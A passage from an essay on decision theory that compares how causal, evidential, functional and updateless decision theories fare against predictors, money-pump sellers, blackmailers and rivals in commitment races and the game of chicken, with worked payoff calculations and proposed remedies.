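This weakens Bomb as a reason to prefer CDT, since CDT also gives up something plausible. It doesn't establish FDT, as the post acknowledges, because Gauthier's rule also gives up the third principle. Policy-level EDT does too. The post's cases also stipulate a predictor who reliably foresees the agent's choice, and FDT's advice is clear only if he does so by modelling how she decides. If he went by her nationality instead, a follower of FDT might also take Box 1 or Box 2.

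## Whether each theory can be exploited by other agents

In Spencer's three-box game, a follower of CDT misses out on $40 she could have had. Someone who can predict her choices may also be able to take money from her. Advocates of FDT claim that its followers cannot be exploited in this way and that they also resist extortion. The claim is harder to defend when the other agents can make commitments of their own.

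### A coin and a mountain

In Death in Damascus, a follower of CDT refuses to pay $1 for a coin that would give her an even chance of living, while followers of EDT and FDT buy it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) reports that causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do without the coin. Joyce holds that once her deliberation has settled, she may go to either city. Arntzenius holds that CDT tells her only what to believe about her choice, not what to do.

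So far she has only missed a bargain, not been exploited. But if she already owned the coin, she would sell it for a cent, giving up a 50% chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares say that someone could use this kind of mistake to turn a follower of CDT into a money pump, an agent who can be led through a series of trades that drain her money, but they don't specify the trades.

Levinstein and Soares also describe a case in which the agent's wavering plays no part. She can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on the mountain, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Dying there is therefore worth $500, while surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death is waiting, either city is better for her than the mountain:

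| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Every standard version of CDT therefore forbids the climb. Followers of CDT die in a city and get nothing, while followers of EDT and FDT climb and get $500. A causal decision theorist can't avoid this result by changing how the agent deliberates. She can still reply, as two-boxers do, that each climber would have done better in one of the cities.

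### Selling boxes to a follower of CDT

That reply is harder to defend when the agent loses her own money. In *Extracting money from causal decision theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both know that the seller's predictions are right 75% of the time.

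Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, Box 1 and Box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and Box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. To a follower of CDT, that box looks worth at least:

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

She buys it. But whichever box she buys has only a 25% chance of containing money, so on average she gets:

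0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Of a hundred such buyers, 75 lose $1 and 25 gain $2, so together they lose $25. Followers of EDT buy nothing. Followers of FDT also buy nothing if the seller's predictions depend on how they decide. If she instead relied on a trait that merely correlates with their choices, such as handedness, followers of FDT who didn't know which trait she used might treat the boxes' contents as independent of their own decision and buy a box too.

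This is a better argument against CDT than Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers can say that Newcomb's predictor offered them less than she offered others. Here, anyone can keep her money by walking away, but a follower of CDT accepts a deal that she will regret as soon as she has paid. People who walk away lose nothing, although a causal decision theorist may point out that they usually leave behind two boxes with $3 in each.

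The seller doesn't need better information than the buyer, because someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to her closed. The predictions don't have to be very accurate either, since even a random guess about which box the buyer will take is right half the time. If they are 55% accurate, the seller can offer $2.10 instead of $3. A follower of CDT still values one of the boxes at five cents or more above its price, and the seller earns an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about five and a half cents. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against humans by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

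With an additional choice, a buyer who follows CDT loses money for certain, not just on average. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. She expects to buy a box and lose an average of $0.25, so she pays the $0.20. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. Someone who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the loss comes from what the buyer would do on Tuesday.

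### How causal decision theorists reply

Causal decision theorists already accept that an agent may want to bind her later self. Before Newcomb's predictor scans her brain, she wants to commit to taking one box, but afterwards she wants to take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the scan explains this change, because it ends her influence over what the boxes contain. In their example, the seller makes the prediction before Monday, and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that would justify the agent changing her mind.

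The buyer might instead choose a box by tossing a coin whose result the seller can't predict. At least one box contains $3, so she would gain at least $0.50 on average. But a follower of CDT never strictly prefers the coin to the box that looks better to her. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing then causes a loss, so a follower of CDT chooses a box herself and loses $0.25 on average, as before.

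#### Staying undecided

Schwarz assumes that followers of CDT should accept a condition called ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once the agent supposes that she will choose it. None of the buyer's options is ratifiable. If she supposes that she will buy Box 1, Box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If she supposes that she will buy neither, both probably contain $3, so she should buy one.

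In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz concludes that the agent should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict what she will end up choosing, she profits on average, so she has no reason to pay on Monday and does better than a follower of EDT, who makes nothing.

If the seller can foresee what the buyer will do, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is then better than buying a box. He can also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything in such a case. On that view, a person who expects to buy a box anyway should pay the $0.20, but CDT hasn't recommended buying the box.

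This defence clears CDT of recommending the loss, but it gives the buyer no reason to keep her dollar. That matters for any agent whose indecision others can foresee. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read. In a separate post, Schwarz says he isn't sure what to say about problems where nothing is stable.

#### Changing how CDT calculates

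Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT that follows the policy it would have been best to commit to before the first decision. This agent avoids the certain loss, because on Monday a policy of refusing both offers is better than paying $0.20. It still loses money on average, because the prediction is already fixed by Monday and a policy of buying one of the boxes still looks better than buying neither.

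This version also makes the agent's choice depend on trivial facts about her past. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Her first decision came before the scan, so she should take one box. If nobody had offered her a peppermint, she should have taken both.

A better repair gives the buyer several sets of probabilities instead of one, including one that makes Box 1 probably empty and another that makes Box 2 probably empty. She judges each purchase by the set that is worst for it. Neither box then looks worth $1, so she keeps her money. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because doing so is $1,000 better under every set. Oesterheld and Conitzer's case therefore doesn't refute two-boxing, although they call it devastating for orthodox CDT.

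#### Paying to swap boxes

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* raises a different problem for CDT. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor who is never wrong has foreseen which box she will end up with. He left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill charging her $100 in the one before it.

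Suppose she has taken A. If she expects to swap, the predictor has put the bill for $100 in A and left B empty, so swapping costs her $60 and saves her $100. If she expects to keep A, then A is empty and B contains $100, so swapping would again leave her $40 better off. A follower of CDT therefore swaps, whichever box she took, and ends up $60 poorer with an empty box. A follower of EDT keeps her box and loses nothing.

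According to Schwarz, Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to different people, who can each choose rationally and still bring about a bad result together. Schwarz doubts this, because people who all care only about the same total shouldn't end up in such a conflict. He compares the case to Newcomb's problem. The follower of CDT was worse off from the start, because before anyone chose, the predictor put a bill in the box that the follower of CDT would take first and nothing in the one that the follower of EDT would take. This defence does not extend to the seller's $1 boxes, because every buyer can refuse them and lose nothing.

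### Mechanical blackmail

Other agents can use threats to exploit followers of causal or evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein, in which a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, and she runs it only if she predicts, with perfect accuracy, that the agent will pay. The agent learns by letter that the program is running.

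Followers of CDT and EDT pay the blackmailer, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. She can foresee this, so she threatens them. Before she made her prediction, both would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse. Followers of FDT refuse without being bound, because they would be threatened and lose $1,000 if their policy were to pay, but would never be threatened if it were to refuse. Followers of EDT are the most exposed to extortion of the three, since they also pay in XOR blackmail.

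#### What refusing costs when the blackmailer makes mistakes

Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects someone who would refuse to pay. The expected losses are:

Policy of paying: $1,000

Policy of refusing: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, for example, refusing costs $900 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a follower of FDT pays if the error rate is 0.011%, but this is a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110. They may have meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

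If the blackmailer misjudges 0.09% of people, a million people who would refuse to pay lose $900 million in total, compared with $1 billion for a million who would pay. But 900 of the refusers bear that entire $900 million loss. Each of them knows, when she refuses, that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that paying $1,000 would save her from losing $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she should still refuse.

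#### A blackmailer who threatens everyone

Refusing deters only blackmailers who take account of it. If they run the program whatever they expect the agent to do, a follower of FDT pays, because the threat doesn't depend on her decision. Suppose that a share s of blackmailers threaten everyone, that the others predict perfectly, and that the agent can't tell which kind she has met. A policy of refusing then costs s × $1,000,000 per blackmailer on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so she pays all of them if s is above 0.1%.

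A blackmailer might therefore want to become someone who threatens everyone. But this is risky for her too, because she loses $1,000,000 each time a victim refuses and gains only $1,000 each time one pays. She profits only if more than about 99.9% of her victims pay. Committing herself in this way gains her money at little risk if the agent would give in, but loses her a great deal if the agent would refuse even a blackmailer who had made that commitment. The result depends on whether the blackmailer or the agent settles on a policy first, and on whether the other takes that policy into account.

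### Racing to commit

The game of chicken has the same problem in a simpler form. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that their payoffs are:

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **She swerves** | 3 each | 1 for her, 5 for the other |
| **She goes straight** | 5 for her, 1 for the other | −10 each |

In the game of Chicken, if one driver visibly throws away her steering wheel, the other should swerve. The driver who commits first gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, without waiting to find out what the other has done, but if both commit, they crash.

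Let c be a driver's probability that the other will commit without looking. If she doesn't commit herself, she swerves when the other has committed, and otherwise both swerve. Her expected payoffs are:

Commit: c × (−10) + (1 − c) × 5 = 5 − 15c

Wait: c × 1 + (1 − c) × 3 = 3 − 2c

Committing is better if c, the probability that the other driver commits, is below 2/13, or about 15%. Two drivers who each put that probability at 10% expect 3.5 from committing and 2.8 from waiting, so both commit and get −10. Their arithmetic was correct, but each underestimated how likely the other was to commit.

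In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warns that agents who commit too soon in this way can cause disasters. He focuses on consequentialists, his term for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their present options came about. Such an agent gives in to a bully because giving in is now the better option, even if the bully made it so. Kokotajlo wrote about the problem partly because people may build AI systems that can commit themselves by modifying themselves.

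The race is more intense when agents can read or predict each other's reasoning. Bluffing is then impossible, as *The Commitment Races problem* points out, and agents are under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer. An agent can also commit "first" without committing earlier in time. A driver who decides after a moment's thought may be easy to predict. If a slower, more careful driver predicts that decision, he has to respond to it, so the careless driver gains the advantage by having thought less.

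People sometimes resist this kind of pressure. Kokotajlo recalls a board game in which a friend said he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Kokotajlo didn't comply.

#### Why UDT's optimality doesn't carry over

The proof that no policy beats the one UDT selects assumes that each policy has a definite value. In chicken, as in the numbers game, a policy's value depends on how the other player responds. If both drivers follow UDT, each may base her policy on a forecast of the other's. Until something determines how they will respond to each other, neither driver's policies have definite values for her to compare.

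Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. Chicken has one in which the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and another with the roles reversed. In a third, each driver goes straight with probability 2/13, so they sometimes crash. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which she goes straight and the other swerves, and UDT gives them no way to agree on one. If each acts on a prior belief that the other will probably swerve, both go straight and crash, even though each has followed the theory correctly.

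Exact twins avoid this because their choices must match. They compare 3 for swerving with −10 for going straight, and both swerve. Followers of FDT who are less alike can't count on their choices matching. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they can tell, choosing policies instead of acts matters only when several agents are involved, and they set the distinction aside. Their examples therefore show how a follower of FDT deals with a blackmailer who responds to her policy, but not what happens when two followers of FDT each wait for the other to respond.

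### Learning about a rival

In the game of Chicken, an agent can avoid crashes by finding out what her rival will do and choosing the best response. But if her rival knows she will do this, he can go straight and make her swerve. If she had ignored what she could learn about him, he might have swerved instead. Researchers who have worked on updateless agents see this as a basic trade-off. Learning helps an agent fit her choice to the facts, but ignoring what she learns can give her a strategic advantage.

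The trade-off also applies to what she can learn by thinking. Considering a rival's incentives tells her something about what he will do. If she now expects him to go straight, her best response is to swerve, and she may regret having thought about his incentives. To avoid this, she may commit after three seconds, using a prior that reflects only that much thought. If she has misjudged her rival, she can no longer correct the mistake.

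If an agent learns everything first and then decides which facts to use, a rival who foresees that decision can still steer her as long as it depends on what she has learned. If it doesn't, she is still choosing by her prior.

#### Yudkowsky's contrary view

Yudkowsky denies that an updateless agent should fear information. He argues that she learns as much as anyone else and responds to each new fact as her earlier self would have wanted, so knowing more never puts her in conflict with her past self or stops her from cooperating with versions of herself who might have seen something different. Knowing something could make her worse off only if another agent punished her for it, and he expects that agent to lose by doing so. He also expects highly intelligent agents to find ways to avoid outcomes, such as a crash, that are worse for everyone than some alternative.

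UDT removes an agent's need to avoid information, but it doesn't ensure that she uses the information well. In a game of Chicken, an updateless agent can look at the other car and go straight anyway, or adopt a policy that depends on what she sees. But she has to choose that policy by her prior, which may lead her to ignore a fact that would have saved her. Two updateless agents with different priors can each choose well by their own priors and still crash.

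Greater intelligence may not solve this either. As a Go player improves, it gets better at beating a particular human but not at beating a copy of itself. Agents who get better at reaching agreements may also get better at extracting a little more from each other. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems, both of which capable AI systems could face. In a collective action problem, they agree on an outcome and need only a way to reach it, which greater capability can provide. In a bargaining problem, they want different outcomes, and greater capability isn't obviously guaranteed to help. Chicken is a bargaining problem, while the twin prisoner's dilemma, which provides some of the best evidence for the newer theories, is much closer to a collective action problem.

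### Proposed remedies

#### Resisting just enough

An agent can make bullying unprofitable without always crashing into bullies. Suppose that she swerves if the other driver swerves, but goes straight with probability r if he goes straight. He gets 3 by swerving and, on average, this by going straight:

(1 − r) × 5 + r × (−10) = 5 − 15r

Going straight is worse for him if r is above 2/15, or about 13%. At 14%, he averages 2.9, so a rival who foresees her policy will swerve. The table compares this policy with the two more obvious ones. Each entry is her average payoff:

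| Her policy | Rival always goes straight | Rival foresees her policy and responds to it | Rival always swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| Learn what he will do and make the best response | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Swerve if he does; otherwise go straight 14% of the time | −0.54 | 3 | 3 |

No policy in the table is best against every type of rival, so her choice depends on which rivals she expects to meet. If she expects 10% to always go straight, 60% to respond to her policy and 30% to always swerve, the expected value is 3.5 for going straight, 2.2 for learning first and about 2.6 for resisting 14% of the time. If she instead expects shares of 30%, 50% and 20%, the values are 0.5, 1.8 and about 1.9. This modest change in her prior makes going straight, the most aggressive policy, the worst of the three instead of the best.

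A minority of drivers can provide the same resistance. If more than 13% of drivers would rather crash than yield to a bully, the bully does worse by going straight than by swerving, even when all the others yield. This gives people a reason to want some drivers who care how a threat came about and are not consequentialists in Kokotajlo's sense.

Measured resistance also requires some agreement about what counts as fair. Suppose two people must divide $10. One thinks an equal split is fair, and the other insists on $6. To make that demand unprofitable, the first accepts $4 slightly less often than five times in six, so that the other averages just under $5. About one deal in six then fails, which is much better than losing every deal. But neither UDT nor FDT specifies which split is fair.

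#### Limiting which facts an agent ignores

Another proposal is that an agent should update on what she calculates but not on what she observes. She would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, which would remove much of the pressure to commit early. She would still pay in counterfactual mugging when a coin decides the result, but not when a digit of pi does, because she would calculate the digit and update on it. Some people accept this loss because such cases are probably rare. The harder problem is that a rival who doesn't follow this rule could still gain an advantage over her by committing before calculating.

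A less rigid agent could let herself revise her commitments when she discovers considerations she had never thought of. This protects her from some of the mistakes in an early prior. But a rival may be able to exploit these exceptions, so she has to decide in advance which discoveries will justify a revision.

#### Changing how commitments work

Agents could also agree that no commitment becomes binding until a fixed delay has passed. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws her commitment, and can make that decision depend on what the others decide. Two drivers who had both announced they would go straight could then back down before they crashed. However, the final decision could start a new race, and the rule helps only if it binds everyone.

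Agents can also protect themselves from exploitation by making commitments that depend on one another. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of an AI system that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other system has committed to the same strategy. Neither can then exploit the other's cooperation. This works well because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The agenda warns that the same ability to make credible commitments could let several parties lock in demands that they can't all satisfy. In chicken, each driver could make a commitment conditional on the other accepting the smaller payoff.

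The agenda's title refers to changes in how parties interact that leave none of them worse off, however their bargaining turns out. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* names one such idea, from Oesterheld and Conitzer, as the closest candidate for how greater capability could dissolve bargaining problems. For example, the drivers might agree in advance that instead of crashing and losing 10 each, they would each pay a fine of 2. They would then be better off whenever bargaining failed, as long as both still chose as if a real crash were at stake. If the smaller penalty made them bolder, bargaining would fail more often. With a fine of 2, going straight is better than waiting whenever a driver thinks the other is less than 40% likely to commit, compared with about 15% when the crash is real.
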